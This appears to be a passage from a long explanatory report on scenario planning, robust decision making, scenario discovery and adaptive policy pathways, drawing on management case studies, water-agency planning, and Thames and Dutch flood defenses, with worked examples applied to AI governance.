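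Job insecurity and the chief executive's power fit the facts of this case better than a shortage of good options or the number of scenarios. A shortage of good options can't be the whole explanation, because the exercise found better ones, and the number of scenarios can't be either, because most of the directors left before there were any. The status quo was also an expensive plan already in motion, so failing to reconsider it meant spending money rather than doing nothing.

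The interviews contained all three forms of avoidance, as you would expect from conflict theory. But O'Keefe and Wright say they have "no clear answer" to whether they could have predicted the outcome, which is much more modest than the claim Wright and colleagues made for the interviews two years earlier. In hindsight, O'Keefe and Wright think they should perhaps have held back the interview notes and gone straight to building scenarios, to bring the team together gradually.

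### Managers absorbed in the distant future

A team can also be very active without connecting its scenarios to what it does. *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* (2012) reports on 18 months of research at a British defense services company, given the pseudonym "Defenserve". Hyperopia means long-sightedness. The top managers at a site with about 1,200 employees used scenario planning extensively and had clear ideas about desirable futures 5 to 50 years ahead, but took little interest in daily operations.

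More than 80% of the site's strategic initiatives had failed in the previous decade, and its staffing costs were an estimated 25% over budget. The managers started too many projects and couldn't agree on two-year goals. Staff grew tired of new initiatives and worried about what was coming next.

The study couldn't show whether scenario planning made the managers long-sighted or long-sighted managers were drawn to scenario planning. Other likely causes were the defense contracts, which typically ran for 10 to 15 years, and the military background of half the managers, who were used to having people follow their orders.

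The same paper finds a similar pattern at British Aluminium, whose directors also had close ties to government. They built a smelter, relying on an informal agreement about power from a new nuclear station. The station came late, and the resulting power costs led the company to close the smelter after ten years. The paper attributes this to an informal fixation on the long term, so long-sightedness doesn't seem to require scenario workshops.

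The managers at Defenserve seem to have pictured mostly futures they wanted. A scenario set should also include unwelcome ones, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when a team considers a wide range of scenarios.

### Too many scenarios or too few good options?

Nobody varied the number of scenarios at any of these companies, or compared them with similar companies that skipped the exercise. The bottler and Beta Co also differed in ways unrelated to scenarios. The bottler had doubled in size in ten years and had little trouble getting money for investment, while Beta Co faced the loss of its main product. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could matter, and say their work builds a theory rather than testing it.

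Beta Co's managers were avoiding their decision before they built any scenarios, so a wide set of scenarios can't have started the freeze. It may have made the freeze worse, but the percentages in the table all come from interviews held before the exercise, so they can't show whether it did.

Conflict theory suggests that an extra scenario can make both the present course and the alternatives look riskier. But it gives people more hope of a better solution only if it helps them think of one. A complacent team like the bottler's may start looking for a better option once it sees the risk in its present course. A team like Beta Co's already sees that risk, so extra scenarios mostly show it new ways each alternative could fail.

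This leads to the testable prediction that a team that already fears both staying its course and changing it will respond with defensive avoidance if it considers more scenarios but no new options. For example, the AI company's managers might add a scenario in which a rival releases a similar model first and another in which a new government punishes delays. If nobody thinks of a limited release, the managers should become more likely to leave the decision to a regulator or play down the test results.

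This kind of freeze could be harder to end than one caused by the unanimity rule. A team can change its decision rule, but managers who are avoiding a decision also talk themselves into thinking the status quo is safer than it is. An experiment should therefore measure how risky people think the status quo is before and after they see the scenarios, as well as whether they postpone the decision or pass it to someone else.

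Researchers could give teams with a failing strategy either three scenarios or nine. Half of the teams in each group would get a list with no option that works in every scenario, and the other half would get the same list plus one option that does. If the prediction is right, extra scenarios will increase avoidance only among teams without the robust option. If avoidance increases with both lists, having more scenarios is itself a problem.

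The most relevant controlled evidence since 2015 comes from *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024). Participants played several rounds of a business simulation in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Those who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy.

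The game always contained a winning alternative, so the experiment tested only the hopeful half of the prediction, that people act when they have a good option. The results support that half. Phadnis and colleagues found something similar in the freight workshops, where experts moved toward flexible options when these were on the list. Neither study tested people in Beta Co's position.

Bad news doesn't always make managers defensive. In *How managers' perceptions about dynamic complexity change* (2023), senior managers from three large organizations took part in simulation workshops on problems that had been intractable and divisive. Shock and surprise helped them revise mistaken views. However, the study tracked perceptions, and managers can perceive a problem quite well and still avoid it, as Beta Co's did.

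The NASA case looks more like Alpha-a, because the leaders who rejected the scenarios weren't short of options. According to Chermack and colleagues, a team chosen from outside the leadership had written those scenarios, and the leaders replaced them with their own, which reinforced their old assumptions. Chermack and colleagues advise leaders to look at attachment to past success, cultural biases and who holds power before they start.

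Meyerowitz (2018) studied fifteen cases with South African executives and found that features of the industry, the organization and its leaders could each help or hinder scenario planning. Perini et al. (2024) also attribute companies' failure to adapt to a combination of causes. A lack of good options is probably one of several causes, and the cases give more reason to suspect it than to suspect the number of scenarios.

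The product design experiment by Parolin and colleagues came closest to adding scenarios without adding options, because everyone chose between two fixed concepts. It showed no clear effect on paralysis, but its participants had no failing strategy of their own to defend.

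## From thousands of futures to a few that matter

Most of the teams and test subjects so far worked with between two and ten scenarios, which people had to write and read. Researchers at RAND have developed a way to use thousands. A computer runs each plan through all of them and helps people find the few conditions under which the plan fails, so that they can improve it. If this works, a team could consider a very wide set of scenarios without being overwhelmed, and doing so could help them find the kind of better option that Beta Co's managers missed.

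The approach is called robust decision making. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

### Predict, then act

Most policy analysts turn the available evidence into a best estimate of the future, then recommend the option that does best if the estimate is right. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act". They think it works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, they think, it tends to lead to gridlock, with people arguing about the forecast instead of the solution, or to overconfidence, with people choosing a solution that fails if the forecast is wrong.

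*Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) shows how much can depend on the forecast. Suppose it costs $20 billion to protect New Orleans against the strongest hurricanes. The benefit depends on how often such hurricanes come, how much damage they do and the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. US rules call for analysts to try both 7% and 3%.

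| Assumptions | Benefit at 7% | Benefit at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| One such hurricane in 500 years, $25 billion of losses | $1.3 billion | $6 billion |
| The risk rises fivefold over the century | $2.4 billion | $23 billion |
| The risk rises fivefold, and each flood costs $60 billion | $4.8 billion | $46 billion |

The project is worth its cost in two of the six cases. Kalra and colleagues point out that people who know this will press for the assumptions that favor the option they already want. When a group tries to agree on the forecast first, its members therefore argue about the decision by arguing over the assumptions in the spreadsheet, which is harder for everyone else to follow.

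### Running the analysis backward

Robust decision making starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which that plan fails. The example below uses made-up numbers to show how the ministry that was considering a separate computer network for hospitals could do this.

The ministry first lists its options, its goals and the things it can't predict. One option is to build the network and let hospitals choose whether to join. The goal is to keep hospitals open during an AI-driven attack, at a cost the ministry can afford. The uncertainties include how fast AI progresses, how many hospitals join and what the equipment costs. Each uncertainty gets a range of values, which can include the expectations of people who disagree about the future.

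Analysts then write a computer model that works out how an option would perform under any combination of those values, with each combination representing one future. They run every option through, say, 1,000 futures and record a failure in each one where the option misses the goal. Next they look for what the failures have in common. They might find that the network mostly fails when AI progress is fast and fewer than 60% of hospitals have joined.

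The ministry can then try to improve the plan, for example by paying for small hospitals' equipment so that more of them join. The analysts run the new version through the same 1,000 futures, see what still goes wrong, and repeat the process. Finally, the ministry compares each version's cost with the number of failures it prevents and decides when further protection isn't worth the price.

This approach requires less of the model than predict-then-act does. The model only has to connect assumptions to consequences well enough to show which assumptions would make a plan fail.

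### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery is the search for what the failures have in common. It produces a "box", a small set of conditions that together define a region of the possible futures. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice, such as the futures with the slowest AI progress. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the futures left.

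Coverage and density measure how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. If the network fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and the box contains 180 futures, of which 150 are failures, then coverage is 75% and density is about 83%.

- Coverage = 150 / 200 = 75%
- Density = 150 / 180 = 83%

The network fails in 20% of all the futures, but in 83% of those inside the box and only 6% (50 of 820) of those outside it. The two conditions are therefore good predictors of when the plan fails, though they miss a quarter of the failures.

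Adding conditions usually raises density and lowers coverage:

| Conditions in the box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 380 | 190 | 95% | 50% |
| Fast progress, few hospitals join | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Fast progress, few hospitals join, equipment prices double | 64 | 60 | 30% | 94% |

The first box contains almost every failure, but half of the futures in it turn out fine. Nearly all the futures in the third box are failures, but it leaves out most of the failures. Analysts have to choose, and they usually also want a box with few conditions, because people have to remember it.

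Lempert and colleagues describe a case in which this search cut a long list of uncertainties down to two. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress created a program to help pay for very large losses. When the program came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that, without the program, Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after an attack.

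RAND's analysts varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and assumed that future Congresses would compensate anywhere from none to all of the uninsured losses. Only two factors did much to determine whether the program saved taxpayers money: how likely an attack with more than $40 billion in losses was, and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The program saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both.

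Congress renewed the program, and Lempert and colleagues say that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. Congress may well have renewed it anyway, as it had in 2005. But the analysis showed how to include unpredictable politics in a model, by treating a future legislature's behavior as a variable and testing its full range of values.

### What happened at a water agency

The best-documented use of the method is at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and about seven times as much recycled water, and it assumed the climate would stay the same.

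RAND's team tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% above the agency's estimate. The plan failed in 120. Using scenario discovery, the team narrowed six uncertain factors to three and found that the plan was likely to fail when rainfall fell by at least 10%, less rain seeped into the ground, and climate change cut water imports more than expected, all in the same future.

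Lempert (2008) reports in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* that the three conditions explain 70% of the failures, which leaves about 36 unexplained. The later summary by Lempert and colleagues, that the plan should otherwise do "reasonably well", is therefore a little too comforting.

The team compared nine versions of the plan. Simply checking every five years whether supply was falling short, and responding if it was, cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose to do this and also to expand its recycling and its storage of water for dry years, which brought the number down to 25. (Plans that change course like this are the subject of the next section.)

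RAND also tested how people reacted, in workshops with the agency documented in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008). The first three workshops compared probability forecasts, the results of scenario discovery, and four ordinary scenarios. The ordinary scenarios combined either a hot, dry climate or a mild one with the agency either meeting or missing its own goals. In the hot, dry climate, the agency ran short of water in 19% of years if it met its goals and in 42% if it missed them. In the mild climate, it never ran short.

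The ordinary scenarios emphasized meeting the goals, while scenario discovery emphasized the climate, since none of its three conditions involved missing a goal. Both matter, because missing the goals makes a dry future worse, but the plan did poorly in dry futures even when the agency met its goals. Managers who saw only the four ordinary scenarios could have concluded that carrying out the existing plan was enough.

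According to Lempert, participants strongly agreed that the discovered scenarios gave results they could use in planning, but only somewhat agreed that the ordinary ones did. They strongly disagreed that scenario discovery was easy to explain to decision-makers, but found the ordinary scenarios fairly easy to explain. They rated the two about equally as a guide to improving the plan.

A fourth workshop presented the possible responses along with the risks. Afterwards, 35% of participants thought the consequences of bad climate change were more serious than they had believed, and 40% thought bad outcomes were more likely. Yet 75% thought the agency's planners were better able to manage the effects, and support for investing early in saving water rose.

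This fits conflict theory, since the participants gained hope of a better solution along with their new worries. Lempert concluded that analysts should present uncertainty together with effective responses. The evidence is thin, though, because no comparison group heard the risks without the responses, and the people who developed the method also ran the workshops and wrote the surveys.

The agency also had an unusually easy choice. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) explains that many local sources of water would be cheaper than imports in the future, so acting early both saved money and reduced risk. Nobody had quantified the remaining obstacles, such as staff time and political capital.

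The work lasted. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's own long-term resources plan, *2015 IRP* (2015), has a section on lessons from climate simulations and, in its appendix, a RAND memo on climate resilience.

### Can people agree on a decision without agreeing about the future?

Kalra and colleagues argue that they can, and that this is the main attraction of testing options first. Their example is a local government choosing among three plans for a forest that affects floods downstream. Expert A expects the future to look like the past. Experts B and C both expect more demand for timber, but B expects more rain and C expects less. Expert D expects less rain and pressure to plant trees.

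The government scores each plan in all four experts' futures, on a scale from −4 to 4, so the experts don't have to settle on one forecast first, as they would under predict-then-act. Plan 1 is the best in A's future, but it scores −2 in B's, where Plan 2 scores 3, so its largest regret is 5. Plans 2 and 3 are never more than 1 point behind the best plan in any future. The government can therefore drop Plan 1, even though the experts still disagree about the rain.

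However, Expert A is sure that the past will repeat itself, so they should still want Plan 1. By their own estimate, they lose up to one point by switching to the robust plan, which they will probably accept for the sake of an agreement. If the robust plan were four points worse in the future they expect, they would have good reason to hold out, and the scores would only make that reason clearer.

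In the earlier AI example, the government that expected a stall refused to agree for this reason, and only the redesigned response capacity could have persuaded it. Computers help less with finding a better option like that than with any other step of the method.

The experts also share the goal of finding the plan with the highest net value. Where goals differ, Kalra and colleagues suggest keeping separate scores, such as money spent and lives saved, so that people don't have to agree on the price of a life before the analysis starts. Separate scores can also show what to add to a plan. For instance, a green belt around Paris would make housing less affordable, so the city could combine it with measures that make building cheaper. But somebody still has to choose when one option saves more lives and another costs less.

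Sometimes there is no robust option to agree on. Conradt, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, projected North Sea cod under 40,000 combinations of fishing levels, climate scenarios and assumptions about how many young fish survive. No fishing strategy was fully robust. They propose that managers examine the trade-off between profit and risk to the fish. This is useful, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between fishers and conservationists.

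The Colorado River is a harder test because seven US states and Mexico depend on it. In a study published in 2012, the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's big dams, used robust decision making to compare ways of closing the gap between the river's supply and demand. The study didn't settle who would take less water in a shortage, and in November 2025 the seven states missed a federal deadline for agreeing on that. Their problem is as much about who bears the loss as about uncertainty in the river's flow, and testing options against possible futures can't remove that kind of conflict.

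Kalra and colleagues base their argument on reasoning and case studies, so it is plausible but unproven. In the agency's case, Lempert and colleagues say the method built consensus even among people who doubted climate change, but give no measurements of this.

The reviews have a similar limit. For *Embracing Uncertainty*, Raucher, Raucher and Kaatz (2015) interviewed 13 water agencies, including Inland Empire and the Bureau. Many had stopped attaching probabilities to climate projections, which they found unhelpful, and had begun to plan for several futures. Many also brought board members and customers into the process earlier. But these agencies were already adapting, and Raucher and colleagues don't claim that they represent the rest or that their decisions turned out better.

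More recent accounts also tend to come from people who use the method. *Navigating the Unknown* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) describes a webinar on successful applications of the method, held for a project on managing California's Delta. The speakers were Lempert and a climate coordinator at the state's water department.

### When the choice of scenarios changes the answer

Someone still has to choose which futures to model, and that choice can change which plan looks best. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2012 study of airport planning by Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but lost to it over a wide range.

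McPhail and colleagues then ran a more systematic test on an imaginary lake. A town decides how much pollution to release each year, and if the pollution passes a threshold the lake may not recover. The researchers took 4,611 pollution plans and grouped 18,000 scenarios into 300 sets of 20 to 100. Some sets clustered around four contrasting futures, some spread evenly over the whole range, and some ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst. They scored every plan's robustness with 11 formulas, including maximin, minimax regret and the plain average.

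The scores often differed by more than 10% between scenario sets, but the order of the plans hardly changed. The team measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two scenario sets order each pair of plans. Ignoring ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If one set ranks three plans as 1, 2, 3 and another as 1, 3, 2, two pairs agree and one doesn't, so the result is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Most of the results were strongly positive.

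The number of scenarios also made no significant difference to the ranking once their range was fixed. A hundred scenarios led to much the same ranking as twenty. The exceptions were mostly unusual formulas, such as those that measure how lopsided a plan's results are.

The lake and airport results probably differ because McPhail and colleagues kept the limits of every factor the same and changed how the scenarios filled the space between them, while the airport study changed the limits. If so, planners should spend more effort on setting the range than on sampling more points within it. But McPhail and colleagues warn that their results are probably specific to the lake, and a high correlation across thousands of plans doesn't guarantee that the same plan ranks first every time.

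Ranking a fixed list of plans is also easier than designing a new one. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* used software to search for the most robust way to manage a reservoir in Tanzania, and the solutions differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios the software was given. In robust decision making, people use a plan's failures to redesign it, so the choice of futures can influence the options themselves.

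It can also influence what planners watch for. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, studied hundreds of people and organizations with rights to water in the Upper Colorado basin. They tested how vulnerable each was to drought, using four sets of futures. One stayed close to recent history, one came from climate projections, one from reconstructions of the distant past, and one covered the full span of the other three. The sets disagreed about which factors mattered most and which users were safest. (The ranking was of water users, so the study doesn't show that a different policy would have won.)

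Quinn and colleagues show that analysts don't stay neutral by covering a range of futures evenly and giving none a probability. Even coverage treats the factors as independent, so a dry decade is as likely to come with one set of conditions as with another, although in nature some conditions occur together. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, they advise planners to use several competing sets of scenarios.

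The definition of failure also matters. In the same basin, *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios* (2020) reports that the factors behind the dangerous scenarios changed with the level of shortage that counted as acceptable. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, adds that neighboring farmers with similar water rights can be vulnerable to quite different things, which an average over all farmers would hide.

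### Where the advice to use three to five scenarios comes from

Guides to scenario planning often recommend three to five scenarios, mostly on the basis of experience. In 2013 Muhammad Amer, Tugrul Daim and Antonie Jetter reviewed the literature and found that this was the range usually suggested, which is evidence of what practitioners believe. Some practitioners avoid three because people tend to take the middle one as the forecast. Wack's complaint about Shell's six scenarios also came from experience.

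The small number of scenarios is partly a by-product of the method. Two questions with two answers each make four scenarios, and Runge, Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, note that such two-factor designs are very common in every field that uses scenarios. Another reason for the small number is the work involved. Runge and colleagues looked at 17 rounds of scenarios that a group of American modeling teams produced during the Covid-19 pandemic, and found that designing a round took between 3 and 86 days, with a median of about a month.

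Runge and colleagues think the design should depend on the purpose. If officials want to choose between two vaccination policies, at least one of the two questions has to be about the policy. The other can be about something uncertain, such as a new variant, so that officials can see whether the same policy is better in both cases. Only 6 of the 17 rounds had this design, and 8 included no decision, mostly because they were meant to show people what might be coming.

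Nobody has tested the three-to-five rule in an experiment. It makes sense as a limit on how many stories a group can discuss in a day, but it doesn't cover how many futures a team should check before picking those stories. McPhail and colleagues found that studies with written storylines typically use about 3 to 9 scenarios, while studies that sample futures by computer use about 100 to 15,000. Scenario discovery connects the two approaches by letting a team check thousands of futures and then discuss one or two boxes. *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems* (Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach by picking drought storylines out of a large set according to how they affect different water users.

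### Cost, models and false reassurance

Kalra and colleagues say that these methods don't have to cost more than traditional analysis. Computing is cheap enough that McPhail and colleagues calculated about 249 million results for their lake. But the Inland Empire work was part of a multiyear project that the National Science Foundation paid for, and climate scientists supplied hundreds of local weather sequences. A small agency or think tank would have to find that expertise.

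A bigger worry is that the computer only tests what people put into the model. If the model leaves out the possibility that a court strikes down the plan, every box will too, however many thousands of futures the team runs. Four written scenarios have the same weakness, but people can see at a glance how little they cover.

The share of futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures the analysts chose, so failing in 25 of 200 futures does not mean a 12.5% chance of failure. RAND's 200 futures for the water agency included only those in which rainfall declined. The plan did well in wetter climates, so adding 200 wetter futures would have lowered the original failure rate from 60% to about 30% without any change to the plan or the climate.

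Coverage and density depend less on which futures analysts include. If they add 1,000 mild futures to the hospital example, none of them failures and none inside the box, the overall failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the box's coverage stays at 75% and its density at 83%. Reporting the conditions under which a plan fails is therefore safer than reporting the number of futures in which it succeeds. Someone then has to judge how likely those conditions are, which brings back some of the forecasting that the method put off, but by then people are arguing about two or three conditions instead of the entire future.

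### Using these tools for AI

Some people who work on AI governance want to use robust decision making. One idea is a free simulation model that think tanks could adapt. It would include tens of thousands of futures that combine political shocks, chip supplies and different governments' reactions. Each think tank would run its proposals through the model, find out where they fail and prepare responses in advance. Consultants could build custom versions for groups without programmers.

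This is difficult for AI risk because nobody has a trusted model of it. Water planners know roughly how rain becomes groundwater and can check their models against decades of records, but no comparable record exists of how governments react to transformative AI.

One answer is to treat the model as uncertain. In the cod study, Conradt and colleagues ran two rival equations for how many young fish a population produces, because the data couldn't show which was right. AI planners could test their options in several models built by people who disagree, and mainly trust the weaknesses that turn up in all of them.

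AI may make simulation models easier to build. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn plain descriptions of a problem into working simulation code. They tested this on the polluted lake and on a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market, and got acceptable models after a few rounds of human correction. Both are textbook-sized problems, and a standard version of the lake model is freely available online. Writing the code is getting easier, but nobody can yet check a model of AI politics against what actually happens.

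A rougher approach needs no simulation. In the earlier AI example, if progress was fast, the licensing law scored 70 if the regulator worked and 0 if politics broke down. Response capacity scored 45 and 35 in the same two cases. Suppose enforcement can also be partial, with a strength e between 0 and 1, and the scores change in proportion. Licensing is then worth 70e and response capacity 35 + 10e, so in a fast future licensing is the better choice only if e is above 35/60, or about 58%. The government can then choose by judging whether more than about 58% of the law's enforcement would survive the next election, without having to predict the result.

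The scores are guesses, so the government should vary them too. If response capacity were worth only 20 in a breakdown, the threshold would fall to about 44%. Because the threshold can move this much, it shouldn't decide the matter alone, but the shift shows that the government should first improve its estimate of how well emergency teams and stockpiles would work without a functioning regulator.

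## Tying scenarios to signposts, triggers and lead times

In RAND's tests, regular checks removed most of the failures in the Inland Empire water agency's plan. With such checks, planners don't have to decide now which scenario is right. They choose a signpost, which is an observable sign of which scenario is unfolding, and a trigger, which is the value of the signpost at which an agreed action starts. The hard part is finishing the action before it is too late.

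### How adaptive pathways work

The best-known method for building such plans comes from Dutch water management. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines an earlier method that mapped sequences of measures over time with another that added monitoring and backup actions to a basic plan.

Planners first set measurable goals. For the lower Rhine, Haasnoot and colleagues' goals were no floods for 100 years, water shortages no more often than now (about once in ten years) and no harm to nature. Planners then test each possible action in scenarios that unfold year by year, and note when it stops meeting the goals. This "sell-by date" comes earlier in some scenarios than in others, and a rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

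Next, planners map the measures they could switch to when one stops meeting its targets. The map looks like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where planners can change to another. In one made-up example, the present policy starts missing its targets after four years, and planners can switch to four other measures. Measures A and D work for a century in every scenario. Measure B lasts about five years, after which planners have to switch again. Measure C also lasts the century, except in scenario X. A scorecard next to the map lists the costs and side effects of each route. C could be a good choice if it is much cheaper than A and D, provided that planners can recognize scenario X in time to switch.

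Planners then pick two to four routes that suit people with different outlooks, and look for first steps that keep those routes open as long as possible. Finally, they set the signposts and triggers and decide whether each trigger should start a correction to the plan, a step to protect it, a move to exploit good news or, if the plan's assumptions have failed, a complete reassessment.

The first step matters because some measures rule out others. The IJsselmeer, a large dammed lake, supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise with it and build higher dikes, so that surplus water still drains out by gravity, or they could keep the lake at its current level and pump the surplus out. A higher lake would also store more water for dry summers, so committing to a fixed level would rule out that way of preparing for drought.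 Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing system would be good enough for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten more.

An extra scenario affects a plan like this if it brings forward a measure's sell-by date or gives planners something new to watch for. They can drop a scenario that does neither.

### The timing condition

A trigger works only if the time left when it fires exceeds the time needed to confirm the signal and put the measure in place.

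Suppose the ministry in the earlier examples postpones building its separate hospital network. It hires testers to attack hospital systems with AI agents every month and will build the network if more than a fifth of the attacks succeed. Building takes 18 months, including budget approval and contracts. The ministry wants three months of results before it spends the money, so it needs 21 months in all. The plan fails if the present defenses stop protecting hospitals before the network is ready.

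| Scenario | Months from first signal to failure | Margin after 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers improve slowly | 60 | 39 to spare |
| Attackers improve steadily | 30 | 9 to spare |
| Attackers improve fast | 14 | 7 too late |

The ministry can safely wait for the trigger if the set contains only the first two scenarios, but not if it includes the third. Skipping the confirmation wouldn't save enough time, because construction alone takes 18 months. The ministry would have to start now, make the measure quicker, or find an earlier signpost. If designs and supplier contracts prepared in advance cut construction to nine months, the whole process would take 12 months, leaving two to spare. An earlier signpost would have to appear more than seven months before the current one.

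Here, considering more scenarios gives a reason to act, although critics fear it will lead to paralysis. Keeping a choice open is valuable, as in the wilderness example, but only while there is still time to make that choice.

Someone can always write a scenario that is too fast for any trigger. If the present defenses could fail two months after the first signal, waiting for a trigger would not work however much the ministry prepared, and it would have to build now or accept the risk. The method can't be used to estimate how likely the fast scenarios are, so the ministry has to judge that itself, but the judgment is now about one number, the months of warning.

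### Why people can agree on a trigger

People who disagree about the future can often accept the same trigger. For example, of the three governments that disagreed about the pace of AI progress, the one that expected a stall blocked the licensing law. Suppose they agree instead that the law takes effect only once progress is clearly steady or fast. If the late start lowers the law's score by 5 points in the steady scenario and 15 in the fast one, the conditional law scores 60, 55 and 70 in the steady, fast and slow scenarios, compared with 50, 10 and 70 for the status quo. A strict unanimity rule would still reject it because it only ties with the status quo in the slow scenario, but the government that expects a stall would lose nothing and so has little reason to use its veto.

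This government agreed because it expected the law never to take effect. If AI progress speeds up, the government may still dislike the law, and it can also dispute the measurement that triggers it. The trigger would then have postponed the argument until there is less time to settle it.

### London's flood plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has protected central London from storm tides since the early 1980s. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, setting out several possible courses of action through the end of the century and beyond.

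One of the plan's main triggers is wear on the barrier. The agency closes the barrier when a high tide would spill over the river walls upstream. Closing it too often prevents proper maintenance of the gates, so the agency limits closures to an average of 50 a year. Higher walls upstream would let higher tides through and reduce the number of closures. The plan fixes how high the walls must be, and the agency moves the dates for raising them as its projections change.

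The Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the ten-year monitoring review, found that the sea at Southend had risen by 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates future closures from sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and river flow. The model's results led the agency to bring forward the first raising of the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050.

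The updated plan came out in 2023, a year late. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the plan moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. For the walls downstream, it allowed 10 to 15 years for planning instead of five.

These changes are good evidence for the method. The Environment Agency found that the work would take longer than it had assumed, and it moved its dates earlier. It also lists new lock gates at Tilbury and a £75 million project on Canvey Island among the work done since 2012.

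The barrier itself is a harder test. Under the 2023 plan, its successor has to be working by 2070, so a choice in 2040 leaves 30 years. But in August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials at the agency had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take as long as 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes 30 years, the government would have to choose by 2030, rather than 2040, to have a new barrier in 2060, and it should have chosen in 2020 to have one in 2050.

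Thirty years is the long end of the estimate, and building the present barrier took only about ten, from 1974. But planners had chosen its site in the late 1960s, and the flood that prompted it was in 1953. To reduce wear, the agency also plans to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods from 2035. Even so, The Greenwich Wire reports that closures are likely to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the higher upstream walls are due.

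With lead times like these, the agency can't wait until it observes 50 closures a year. It acts on projections, so it still depends on forecasts, which adaptive plans are meant to rely on less. The reported date for replacing the barrier moved by 10 to 20 years within about three years of the update.

Keeping the options open has drawbacks too. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier's future, and says the agency will need the right to land for all of them until it chooses one. Two areas where a new barrier might go cover 4 and 7 square kilometers, in a region where land is in high demand. Four of the options have very similar balances of costs and benefits. That weakens the case for waiting, because choosing the second best of the four would lose little, while choosing too late could lose a great deal. Waiting would still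 be worthwhile if new evidence could show which option is best. For example, one option, storing flood water on marshes, depends on more reliable flood forecasts.

### The Dutch and New Zealand plans

By law, a government commissioner proposes the Dutch Delta Programme each year, and a dedicated fund provides more than €1 billion annually. For the IJsselmeer, the government decided in 2014 to put pumps in the dam, keep the average winter water level unchanged until 2050, and allow a more flexible level in summer. It left open a limited rise after 2050.

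The method recommends these modest improvements as a first step, but a government that simply wanted to avoid an expensive decision would choose them too, so we can't infer its motive from the choice alone. The motive matters partly because large works can take decades. After the flood of 1953, the Dutch took about half a century to complete their dams and barriers, according to ClimateChangePost. If the country started new large works in 2050 and they took as long, they would be ready around 2100.

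New Zealand is an example of how adaptive pathways planning spreads. In 2017 Judy Lawrence and Marjolijn Haasnoot described how officials near Wellington played a simulation game in which teams manage a river through decades of floods and droughts. Players choose measures, see how they perform in the simulated climate, and often have to change course. The regional council then used adaptive pathways in planning for the Hutt River, and the national government recommended them in its 2017 guidance to councils on coastal hazards.

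Lawrence and Haasnoot think the game helped, along with well-timed research and people who carried ideas between scientists and officials. They had promoted the method themselves, and nobody compared the council with a similar one that didn't play, so the game's contribution is unknown. Still, playing through a sequence of surprises probably makes switching plans feel more normal than reading about it does.

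Adopting a method is also a weaker result than acting on it. On the Hawke's Bay coast, community panels recommended a sequence of measures for each stretch of shore in 2018. The three councils then spent years working out which of them should carry out the measures and how to pay for them.

### How triggers fail

Some signals are noisy. By February 18, 2014, the Environment Agency had closed the Thames Barrier 43 times in a single year, which is close to the limit. But Carbon Brief reports that 38 of those closures were for river flooding after heavy rain and only five were for the tide. A trigger based on one year's count could easily have fired because of one wet winter. An average over several years is more reliable but takes longer to show a change. The agency's 2021 review similarly found that river flows were rising, but natural variation made it hard to tell whether the rise would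 last.

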